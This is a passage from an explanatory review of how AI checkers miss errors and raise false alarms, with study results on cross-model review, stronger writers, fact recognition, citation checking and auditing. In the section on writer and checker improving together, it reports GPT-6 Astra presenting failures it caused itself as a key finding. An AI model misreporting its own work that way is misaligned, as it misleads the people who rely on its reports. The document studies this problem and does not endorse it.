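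Adding the second model clearly helped here, but maybe not because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Also, 56.7% was the best result among the pairings of separate runs, and the worst was 44.7%.

Repeated runs also agreed less when models reviewed whole documents than when they judged single items. In Song's data, two reviews by the same Claude model shared only about half of their findings. When Mahmud had three models judge each circuit module five times, all five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and taking the majority did not improve accuracy. A model reviewing a long document may pass over an error without considering it, so a second reading has a chance of finding it, whereas a majority vote would count the first reading as approval.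 However, when Litvak reran the same models on the same papers, the reruns found no additional errors.

Pooling can also add false alarms, which are easy to overlook in studies that report only errors caught. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, counting duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right. *The More the Better?* (2026) counted false alarms by using items known to be free of defects. In its financial review task, splitting six requirements among three agents running the same model caught more defects but raised more false alarms. When missed defects and false alarms were weighted equally, the two effects largely cancelled out.

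### The experiment that would settle the question

The best test would have many current models answer the same questions and then check every model's answers, including their own. The errors would be natural, and researchers could count false alarms on the correct answers. Each existing study meets some of these conditions.

| Study | Natural errors | Models check their own and others' work | False alarms counted | Models tested |
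|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but across models only in a smaller test | Six small open-weight models |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37 open-weight models from 2025 or earlier |
| Mahmud | Mostly | No | Yes | Twelve, including some from 2026 |
| Song | No, planted | Only for Claude's documents | Yes, but some may be real errors | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models |

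The analysis would have to adjust for each checker's leniency and for the difficulty of each writer's errors, as Jin and colleagues did. If miss rates were then higher only when a model checked its own work, using a different model as the checker would solve much of the problem. If all the models missed the same errors, neither switching checkers nor pooling their judgments would help much, and a checker would need outside evidence to catch those errors. The answer could differ by kind of error, so the questions should include both facts a model has to remember and problems it can work through.

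## Whether more capable models make missed errors rarer

Many of the models in these studies are already out of date, and newer ones could miss fewer errors or more. A better model knows more and reasons more accurately, so it should catch errors that an older checker would miss. But developers also use better models to write the text being checked, and the errors those models still make may be harder to spot. For example, a strong model might overlook a single case and reason correctly from there, rather than contradict itself halfway through a solution as a weak model might.

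Zhou and colleagues tested both expectations in one experiment. They used 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both writers and checkers. The 12 benchmarks they drew on supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning about text. Each model answered each problem 64 times. They used the share it got right to measure its ability to solve problems, and the average of that share across models to measure how easy the problem was. Each checker then judged eight of each writer's answers per problem, half of them wrong where possible.

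### Harder problems

Checkers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems but did not catch wrong answers more consistently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty checkers in AI training, reports that the false alarm rate in this experiment was 49.0% for the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

The false alarms arose partly because checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's checks, and it found them in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems.

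### Stronger writers

Checkers caught a smaller share of errors when the text came from a more capable model. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The trend was the same in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. Stronger models tend to fail on harder problems, which could also have caused this pattern. To reduce that effect, the researchers used only problems that every writing model had got wrong at least once.

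Gupta and Joshi cite this fall from 0.68 to 0.17 to warn that when a model is trained on a checker's verdicts, the checker may catch fewer errors as the model improves. In the experiment, the checker, its prompt and the problems stayed the same while the writer changed. But the writers were different finished models, not one model at successive stages of training. Qwen3-32B also comes from the same developer as the checker, so the two may make similar errors, which could explain some of the drop. Faulty reference labels could also explain some of it, because a strong writer makes few real errors, so correct answers mislabelled as wrong would make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

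Zhou and colleagues also had a model search the wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in stronger writers' answers. One problem asked for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. Stronger writers more often made an early mistake and stayed consistent with it, so the checker had no contradiction to find.

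This can shorten the time a checker stays useful. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on answers from particular models. Most struggled with answers from newer models but handled answers from older ones fairly easily.

### Stronger checkers

Across all problems, models that solved more were also better checkers. Zhou and colleagues measured checking ability by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers passed. Guessing would score 50%. The correlation between solving and checking was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty but weaker on the easiest and hardest ones.

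On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as checkers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem can still miss a subtle flaw in another model's solution.

A strong checker added little in some settings. The researchers compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by discarding the answers that each one rejected. The two gave similar results when the writer was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard, because neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points in those settings.

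GPT-4o was more useful as a checker when weaker models wrote the answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, and 2.5 points behind afterward. On the same problems, the Qwen3-4B answers that GPT-4o accepted were right 95.4% of the time, while GPT-4o's own answers were right 95.2% of the time. These figures don't account for the resources needed to replace rejected answers.

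### Better checkers on the same errors

Those results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer studies give several checkers the same set of errors, which separates improvements in checking from improvements in writing.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models at checking AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded the proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. Almost all of the stronger models' advantage came from missing fewer errors. On average, the smaller models' miss rate was 13.3 points higher, while the false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

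The smaller models had the mathematical ability to catch many of the errors they missed. Sometimes the checker repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it filled in a missing argument, then passed the proof as if the writer had included it. One prompt made use of this gap-filling by telling the checker to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 prompts, each taking a different approach, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 errors, although some of the prompts produced false alarm rates of up to 37.3%.

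To reduce the false alarms, Naik and colleagues built a second set of prompts and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 calls approved it. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. A better procedure can improve accuracy about as much as using a larger model, though this one takes 12 calls per proof.

The best current models do very well when they can redo the work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) had 12 models check calculations used in radiation treatment and medical imaging, and half of the calculations contained a planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, but a checker that did no calculation would have caught only 37% of them at a 5% false alarm rate. Four of the other seven models raised significantly more false alarms when they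 saw the final result without the steps. This fits the pattern in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, since a checker that can't see the steps has to rely on its own solution.

Nusrat also ran a smaller test of one subtle mistake, leaving out a correction for distance from the radiation source. The three best models caught it in all 20 worksheets, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 as correct. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of 20 calculations of its own. Claude Opus 5.5 had applied it in all 20 of its own calculations, but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number.

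Comparisons between versions of the same model also mostly favour the newer one, though not on every task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested whether models reject problems with no valid solution. Among 24 such problems that both Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 answered, the newer model rejected 19 that the older one accepted, and the reverse never happened. The models were solving these problems rather than reviewing someone else's answers. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), models looked for flaws in requirements (statements of what a planned system must do), and performance did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median catch rate of 10%, compared with 13% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

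A fixed set of errors can show that checkers have improved, but those errors don't become subtler as AI writers improve. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones writers make themselves. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that checks answers drawn from databases. The system's AI-based checks held back 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but the full system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the writer had produced itself.

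### Longer reasoning

Developers can also make a checker stronger by letting it reason for longer before its verdict. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. Both caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, which the ordinary models had not done. Like the ordinary models, they caught fewer errors as the writers became stronger and raised more false alarms on harder problems.

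Extra reasoning can reduce both missed errors and false alarms. In the clinical-note study, Fox and colleagues used an automatically written prompt to have the checker list the relevant facts and look for each one. With little room to reason, the checker caught 23.0% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 21.9% of the complete ones, so passing the check barely changed the odds that a note had an omission. With the same prompt and a larger reasoning budget, it caught 32.1% and wrongly flagged 2.1%, so passing lowered those odds by about 30%. The larger budget gave almost no improvement with the researchers' best handwritten prompt.

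The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared models' verdicts with reference grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the grades on 84% of 200 proofs at its default setting, and about four times as much reasoning, at four times the cost, did not change that figure. For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement rose from 72% at the lowest reasoning setting to 84% at the highest. These figures don't show whether GPT-OSS-120B missed fewer errors or raised fewer false alarms.

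*OSReward* (2026) found a similar pattern among models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Reasoning raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 2.8 points and the strongest judge's by 0.4. In 88% of their mistakes, the judges accepted a task that the agent had not completed. They did this especially often in long tasks, where the last five screenshots they were given could not confirm that the agent had finished.

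### When the writer and checker improve together

When a model checks its own writing, a new model replaces both the writer and the checker, so its judgement has to improve enough to catch its subtler errors. Even the strongest models still produce work that needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The test measured the quality of the models' work, not how well they would have judged it.

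A strong model's errors can be subtle, as an example from an earlier round shows. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That interpretation is consistent with the data, and a checker that saw only the written conclusions might well accept it.

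### How more errors can slip through a check while fewer reach the reader

The number of errors that reach readers depends on how many the writer makes and what share of them the checker misses. A better writer makes fewer errors, so a higher miss rate does not necessarily mean that readers receive worse text.

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 answers by a weaker writer, 300 of which are wrong. It misses 32% of the errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama-3.1-8B, and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. The operator then switches to a stronger writer and keeps the checker. The miss rate rises to 83%, as it did with Qwen3-32B, and the false alarm rate stays at 10%. The table shows two possibilities for how many errors the new writer makes. (Only the miss rates come from the experiment.)

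| Writer | Wrong before checking | Miss rate | Errors that pass | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 300 | 32% | 96 | 13.2% |
| Stronger, 200 errors | 200 | 83% | 166 | 18.7% |
| Stronger, 100 errors | 100 | 83% | 83 | 9.3% |

The residual error rate falls if the new writer makes fewer than about 142 errors. At 100 errors it falls even though the checker misses a much larger share of them, but at 200 it rises despite the better writer. In general, when the false alarm rate stays the same, the residual error rate falls only if the odds of an error before checking fall by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. Here the miss rate rises by a factor of about 2.6.

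The checker also becomes less useful when the writer is stronger. With the weaker writer, it lowers the share of wrong answers from 30% to 13.2%, and 74% of its flags are real errors. With the stronger writer at 100 errors, it lowers the share only from 10% to 9.3%, and 16% of its flags are real errors. Most of the improvement the reader sees comes from the writer. A checker that missed 50% of the stronger writer's errors, with the same false alarm rate, would lower the share of wrong answers to 5.8%.

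## What a checker can know about facts without looking them up

Longer reasoning can help a checker redo a calculation, but for a bare fact a closed-book checker has only its memory.

People miss false references too. GPTZero, a Canadian AI-detection company, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found at least 100 invented citations (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives the number of affected papers as 51, while Fortune (2026) gives at least 53. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and they were free to look up the references. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about checking without lookup, but it shows that invented references can look ordinary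 to specialists.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

To recall a fact, a model has to produce the whole answer word by word, but to recognise one it only has to accept or reject a proposed answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how these two abilities develop during training. They treat this separately from the general case of checking being easier than writing, because a model can't work out a bare fact by calculation.

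Outsiders can't tell how often a commercial model saw a given fact in training, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They produced ten differently worded sentences for each fact and used them to train eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right answer and to reject a wrong one. The training data contained none of these questions. They also used control questions to test whether a model had simply started to associate Hoibalbali with any disease, including malaria.

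Scoring recognition takes some care, because a checker that approves everything will be right 90% of the time if 90% of the proposed answers are right. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f* as before, the score and its correction are

$$U_V = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-m)$$

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(b,\,1-b)$$

The first line is the share of verdicts that are correct. The second line is that share minus the score a checker would get by always giving the more likely verdict. Davidson and colleagues describe the generation-verification gap by comparing this corrected score with the share of questions the model answers correctly by itself.

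The correction can give a useful checker a negative score. The checker in the first section's example missed 40% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct claims. When 10% of claims are wrong, 87% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 90% for approving everything, so its corrected score is −3 points. Yet only 4.7% of the claims it approves are wrong. The score is negative because it counts a false alarm the same as a missed error. When half the claims are wrong, the same checker scores +25 points.

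All eight models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could recall them. For a time, they could judge proposed answers well above chance but could produce almost none of the correct answers themselves. The gap between recognition and recall usually shrank with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

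This supports the idea that a closed-book checker can catch a factual error in an answer it couldn't have supplied, though only if it has seen the fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. Other researchers had found no gap between recognition and recall on a common set of trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to models having seen those facts often enough to do both.

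### Why outdated claims pass

In another experiment, once a model had learned that Hoibalbali was the cure, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. When asked to name the cure, the models gave the new answer. When asked about each answer separately, they accepted the new one and still accepted the old one. None of the new sentences had stated that the old answer was wrong.

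Real updates usually work the same way. Suppose a battery company replaced its chief executive shortly before a checker's training data ends, and a report still names the predecessor. The training data contains years of articles that name the predecessor and a few that name the successor, but hardly any that say the old claim is false. The checker might give the new name when asked who runs the company, but also approve the old one when asked whether the report is correct.

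This suggests asking the checker an open question before it sees the claim, as Chain-of-Verification does, and then comparing its answer with the claim. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this, and it works only if the model can recall the new fact. It can't help when the fact changed after the training cutoff, the date the model's training data ends, because the checker then has only the old answer.

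The researchers used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, to look for the same effect in commercial models. They asked the models whether a given song had held a given rank in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because Gemini 3 Flash made the mistake about equally often with songs from earlier and later weeks and so may have confused neighbouring dates. GPT-5.4, however, made it more often with songs from earlier weeks.

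### Recognition in commercial models

Davidson and colleagues tested models on other real facts, using three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. People write a great deal about the index values and very little about the lottery numbers. Without a search tool, the models had to state each value, accept the true value and reject an altered one.

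The models did better on facts with more coverage. They could neither recognise nor recall the most obscure facts, could recognise but not reliably recall better-covered ones, and could do both with the best-covered ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, so passing its check cuts the odds that a score is wrong by a factor of more than six. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, GPT-5.4 would accept only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

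Averaged over all three kinds of record, the results were less impressive.

| Model | Facts recalled | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 71% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 25% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 44% | 22% |

GPT-5.4 Nano has the largest gap between recognition and recall of the six models, at 39 points, because the published gaps are not corrected for guessing. It recalled nothing, and 39% of its verdicts were correct, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It was more likely to accept a wrong value than a right one, so a large gap does not show that a model is a good checker.

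Nano usually declined to state facts about the less-covered subjects, but none of the models ever declined to judge a proposed answer. An operator therefore can't count on a checker to admit it doesn't know. In two responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged lottery numbers by guessing about the question rather than recalling the draw. In one, it accepted the numbers, reasoning that statements in such prompts often match the record. In the other, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up as a test.

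More reasoning didn't help the models recall more facts, but it did make them more likely to accept claims, whether true or false. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's false alarm rate fell from 18% to 10%, but its miss rate rose from 36% to 39%. GPT-5.4 Mini's miss rate rose from 46% to 57%.

A second model catches only some of the errors that the first one misses. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17.2% of cases, 2.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Researchers created these false scores by altering the numbers at random. A model may miss more of the errors it makes itself, as in Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test.

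### References checked from memory

A reference combines several facts, and a checker may know some of them but not others. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well checkers find bad references in a set of 2,526, of which 1,036 are correct. The bad references cover 14 kinds of fault. Some are crude, such as a publication date in the future or authors named John Doe and Jane Smith. Others attach the wrong authors to a real title, change one word of a title ("Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need") or invent the whole work. The researchers made most of the faults themselves, but 108 came from real documents.

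Twelve models judged 1,119 of the references without looking anything up. They caught between 48% and 92% of the bad references and flagged between 5% and 70% of the good ones. More than half of the references in this set were bad, a far higher share than in most real documents. The last two columns show what six of the models would do with 1,000 references if 2% were bad, the rate that Kim and colleagues use for conference papers.

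| Model | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Of 1,000 references: bad caught / good flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 10 / 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 18 / 151 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 18 / 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 15 / 223 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 17 / 403 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 18 / 688 | 3% |

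Of the references Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags, 10.4% are actually bad (18.3/(18.3 + 157.8)). DeepSeek-V3.2 catches almost the same number of bad references, but someone would have to look up about 700 flagged references to find them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are the most reliable of the six models', but it misses half of the bad references.

Even 2% may be too high a base rate for conference papers. If the 4,841 NeurIPS papers averaged 40 references each, the 100 invented citations GPTZero found would be about 0.05% of the total, and only about one in 350 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct. GPTZero's count is a minimum, though, and covers a narrower class of fault. The base rate can be much higher in text that AI drafts from memory. An earlier hand check of short literature reviews by ChatGPT found that 18% of GPT-4's citations and 55% of GPT-3.5's were invented. At a base rate of 20%,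 59% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct.

Kim and colleagues also tested four models on 341 of those ChatGPT citations, which cover 42 topics across the sciences and humanities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each caught 96% of the articles that ChatGPT had invented outright, but Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 35%. A good closed-book checker might therefore catch the invented article in the battery report, provided its knowledge of the literature is better than the writer's. In this test, the checkers were much newer than the models that wrote the citations. GPT-4's faulty citations were already harder to catch than GPT-3.5's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 58% of GPT-4's and 94% of GPT-3.5's.

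The two models did much worse when a citation gave the wrong authors for a real article, catching 18% and 25% of these errors, though there were only 12 such citations. Swapped authors and slightly altered titles were also the hardest errors for almost every model to catch on the main set. A model can catch many invented articles with only a vague sense of which articles exist, but it needs to know exactly who wrote an article to catch a wrong author.

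### Papers newer than the training data

A checker that flags unfamiliar references will also flag real papers that were not in its training data. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 bad references. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of these newer papers, compared with 41% of papers from 2021 to 2023. Llama 4 Maverick's false alarm rate rose from 15% to 76%. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged more than 59% of the newer papers. Llama 4 Maverick's catch rate also rose, from 61% to 94%, but only because it was flagging most references, real or bad.

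Two models wrongly flagged the newer papers about as often as the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12% of the newer papers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7%. They may be better at allowing for the limits of their knowledge, or their training data may have included these papers. A follow-up test favoured the first explanation for Claude Opus 4.7 but didn't rule out the second.

The researchers then added a note to the prompt reminding the model that its training data has a cutoff and telling it to answer "uncertain" if it couldn't recall a paper with confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer for 49% of the newer references and 9% of the older ones, and its false alarm rate on the newer ones roughly halved. GPT-5.1 stopped raising false alarms on the newer papers, but it called 94% of the newer references and 53% of the older ones uncertain. Qwen3-235B called at least 95% of each group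 uncertain. The note led those two models to abstain often, but it didn't enable them to identify which papers they couldn't have seen.

Rates like these can also change while a model's name stays the same. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's catch rate on the main set rose from 75% to 91% and its false alarm rate from 7% to 15%, with the same prompt and settings. (The table above uses the September results, while the comparison of older and newer papers uses those from May.)

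### When lookups raise false alarms

Two models caught more bad references when they could look them up, but they also raised more false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per reference in bibliographic databases, its catch rate rose from 84% to 97% and its false alarm rate from 41% to 48%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use bibtex-updater, a program by the same researchers that compares references with several databases, its catch rate rose from 78% to 99% and its false alarm rate from 13% to 43%. If 2% of references were bad, Claude would miss fewer than one bad reference per 1,000 checked, down from about four, but the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 11% to 4%.

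The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. But each database covers only part of the literature, so many genuine papers are missing from at least one. A lookup can also fail for technical reasons, as when one database was rejecting the researchers' access key. A checker that treats a failed request as "no record found" can then flag a genuine paper.

To isolate the effect of this rule, Kim and colleagues searched three databases for the title of every reference, without a language model.

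| Rule | Bad references caught | Good references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 42% | 20% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

The strictest rule misses most bad references because many of them have a real title with wrong details. A better checker would look for contradictions between the reference and the record, and would search further if one database has no record of it.

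In outline, the researchers' arrangement has two stages. First, bibtex-updater compares each reference with the databases and returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". It settled 882 of the 1,119 references. A language model that could look things up then examined the other 237, and the arrangement flagged any reference that neither stage could settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, the arrangement caught 99% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the good ones. If 2% of references were bad, about 35% of the references it flagged would actually be bad. On a second set of references, it again caught 99% of the bad ones but flagged 5.8% of the good ones, which lowers that share to 26%.

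Kim and colleagues call this score an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The tool's steps partly mirror the benchmark's categories of fault, so it may do worse on faults outside those categories. The ranking also depends on what counts as a bad reference. If flagging a real paper cited with the wrong conference name counts as a false alarm, bibtex-updater alone does better than the two stages together.

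### Biomedical claims with and without the evidence

References are relatively easy to look up because a database either has a matching record or doesn't. A claim about what research has found is harder to check, since the checker has to find the right paper and then interpret it. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saglain, 2026) reports a test of two small Gemini models on the same 100 biomedical claims with four different amounts of evidence. The models had to decide whether the literature supported each claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. In the search conditions, they used PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

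| Evidence available | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 55% correct | 59% correct |
| One search, with the claim as the query | 53% | 49% |
| Up to four searches, with queries by the model | 62% | 62% |
| The right abstracts supplied | 86% | 79% |

With only 100 claims, none of the differences among the first three rows is statistically significant for either model. The results are compatible with search adding nothing here, but also with a moderate gain from letting the model write its own queries. The last row's lead over the third, 24 and 17 points, is significant for both models. Part of that lead may come from how the claims were labelled, because the labels record what those particular abstracts show, whereas a search of PubMed in 2026 may turn up newer papers that disagree.

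The single search did badly because it rarely found the right paper. It retrieved a relevant abstract for only four of the 64 claims that the labelled evidence supported or contradicted. Both models judged all four correctly. When the models wrote their own queries, usually a few key terms, they found the right abstract for about 20% of the claims. On average, they used fewer than two of their four available searches.

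The single search didn't improve accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistake the models made. Without evidence, they answered "not enough information" for only 4% and 9% of the claims, when the correct share was 36%. After one search, they gave that answer for 59% and 70%. In a review, poor search therefore produces false alarms if the operator treats such answers as flags, and missed errors if the operator treats them as passes.

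Saglain also examined the papers that the models cited. In the closed-book condition, the models gave 335 PubMed identifiers, and 327 belonged to real papers. PubMed identifiers are plain numbers, so a made-up one will often match some paper. A language model from another family judged only three of the 327 papers relevant to the claim. For one claim about immune signalling, the cited paper was "The proper eyeglasses for children". When the models wrote their own searches, the same judge rated 67% of the citations relevant. In testing, the judge had accepted 21 of 25 relevant abstracts and none of 25 irrelevant ones.

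A checker that only confirms an identifier exists would have passed nearly all of the useless citations. A correct title and author list isn't enough either, because a writer can cite the right paper for a claim that isn't in it. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), models answered difficult questions in law, medicine, research and programming, with citations where possible. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were unsupported without web search and about 30% with it. Many of the remaining errors were details that the cited source didn't contain.

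To catch those, a checker has to read the source itself. Search tools often return only short extracts, which may omit the passage that supports a true claim or appear to support a false one. Fan and colleagues compared a checker using full texts with one using extracts on about 120 claims. The first agreed with people 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim and the second 82%, a difference of only about seven claims.

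### What a lookup adds

Saglain's results suggest that finding the evidence was the main difficulty, since both models did well once they had the right abstracts. But a checker can also give the wrong verdict when it has the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, testing an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims.

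The system first searched tiny collections made up almost entirely of relevant passages. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the evidence should have settled them, and in 33 of these cases the model had everything it needed. The model gave no verdict in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that automatic rules later overturned. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain, because the problem arose after the search.

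When the researchers switched to full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Search was now a real obstacle, but the elaborate procedures still didn't recover the loss. The result comes from one small model, and a stronger one might search better. Still, it shows that searching more often doesn't guarantee that a checker will find what it needs.

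A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a claim is false. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from articles whose subjects Wikipedia also covers. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't contain enough information to decide the other 30.5%. A checker that flagged every unsupported claim would flag nearly a third of all the claims, and Wikipedia would contradict only about 4% of those flagged. Some of the undecided claims are surely false too, but checking them against Wikipedia can't show which.

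Lookup helps most with exact details, recent events and obscure facts, where a closed-book checker has either no stored information or information too vague to catch a wrong name or number. The checker may already do well on well-known facts without lookup. In both cases, the gain depends on finding a relevant source and interpreting it correctly. If the search returns the wrong papers, the checker still has to rely on its memory, and it may treat the failed search as evidence that the claim is wrong.

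## How missed errors are measured

Most of the miss rates so far come from tests in which researchers had a reference label for every item. Someone who runs a checker on new text has no such labels. They can check how many of the flags are real errors, but any missed errors remain among the unflagged claims, which nobody checks again.

Suppose a checker flags 1,500 of 10,000 claims, and a person finds that 600 of those (40%) are errors. The checker's miss rate is zero if the 8,500 claims it passed are all correct, but 90% if 5,400 of them are wrong. The flagged claims would be the same in both cases, so reviewing them measures the checker's precision but not its miss rate.

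User complaints have a similar limitation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that goes to rule-breaking content. That share correlates only weakly with the user reports the company confirms, because many harms go unreported and some users don't report content they were looking for.

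### Auditing both piles

The most direct way to measure missed errors is to check random samples of both the claims the checker passed and the claims it flagged, then use the error rate in each sample to estimate the total number of errors in that group.

| Pile | Claims | Checked by a person | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 100 | 40 | 600 |
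| Passed | 8,500 | 425 | 20 | 400 |

The checker missed 400 of an estimated 1,000 errors, a miss rate of 40%. It also flagged 900 of an estimated 9,000 correct claims, a false alarm rate of 10%.

With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 29% to 52%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passed pile, where the estimate is based on only 20 errors. Even if the person had found no errors in the 425 passed claims they checked, the whole pile could still contain about 60 errors.

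When the checker or the writer is good, few of the claims the checker passes are wrong, so it can make sense to sample more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose the checker expressed doubt about 500 of the claims it passed. A person checks 200 of those and finds 40 wrong, then checks 400 of the other 8,000 and finds 15 wrong. That implies 100 missed errors in the first group and 300 in the second, for a total of 400 again. Pooling the samples would give 55 wrong out of 600 and an estimate of nearly 780 missed errors, which is too high because the doubtful claims make up a third of the sample but only 6% of all passed claims.

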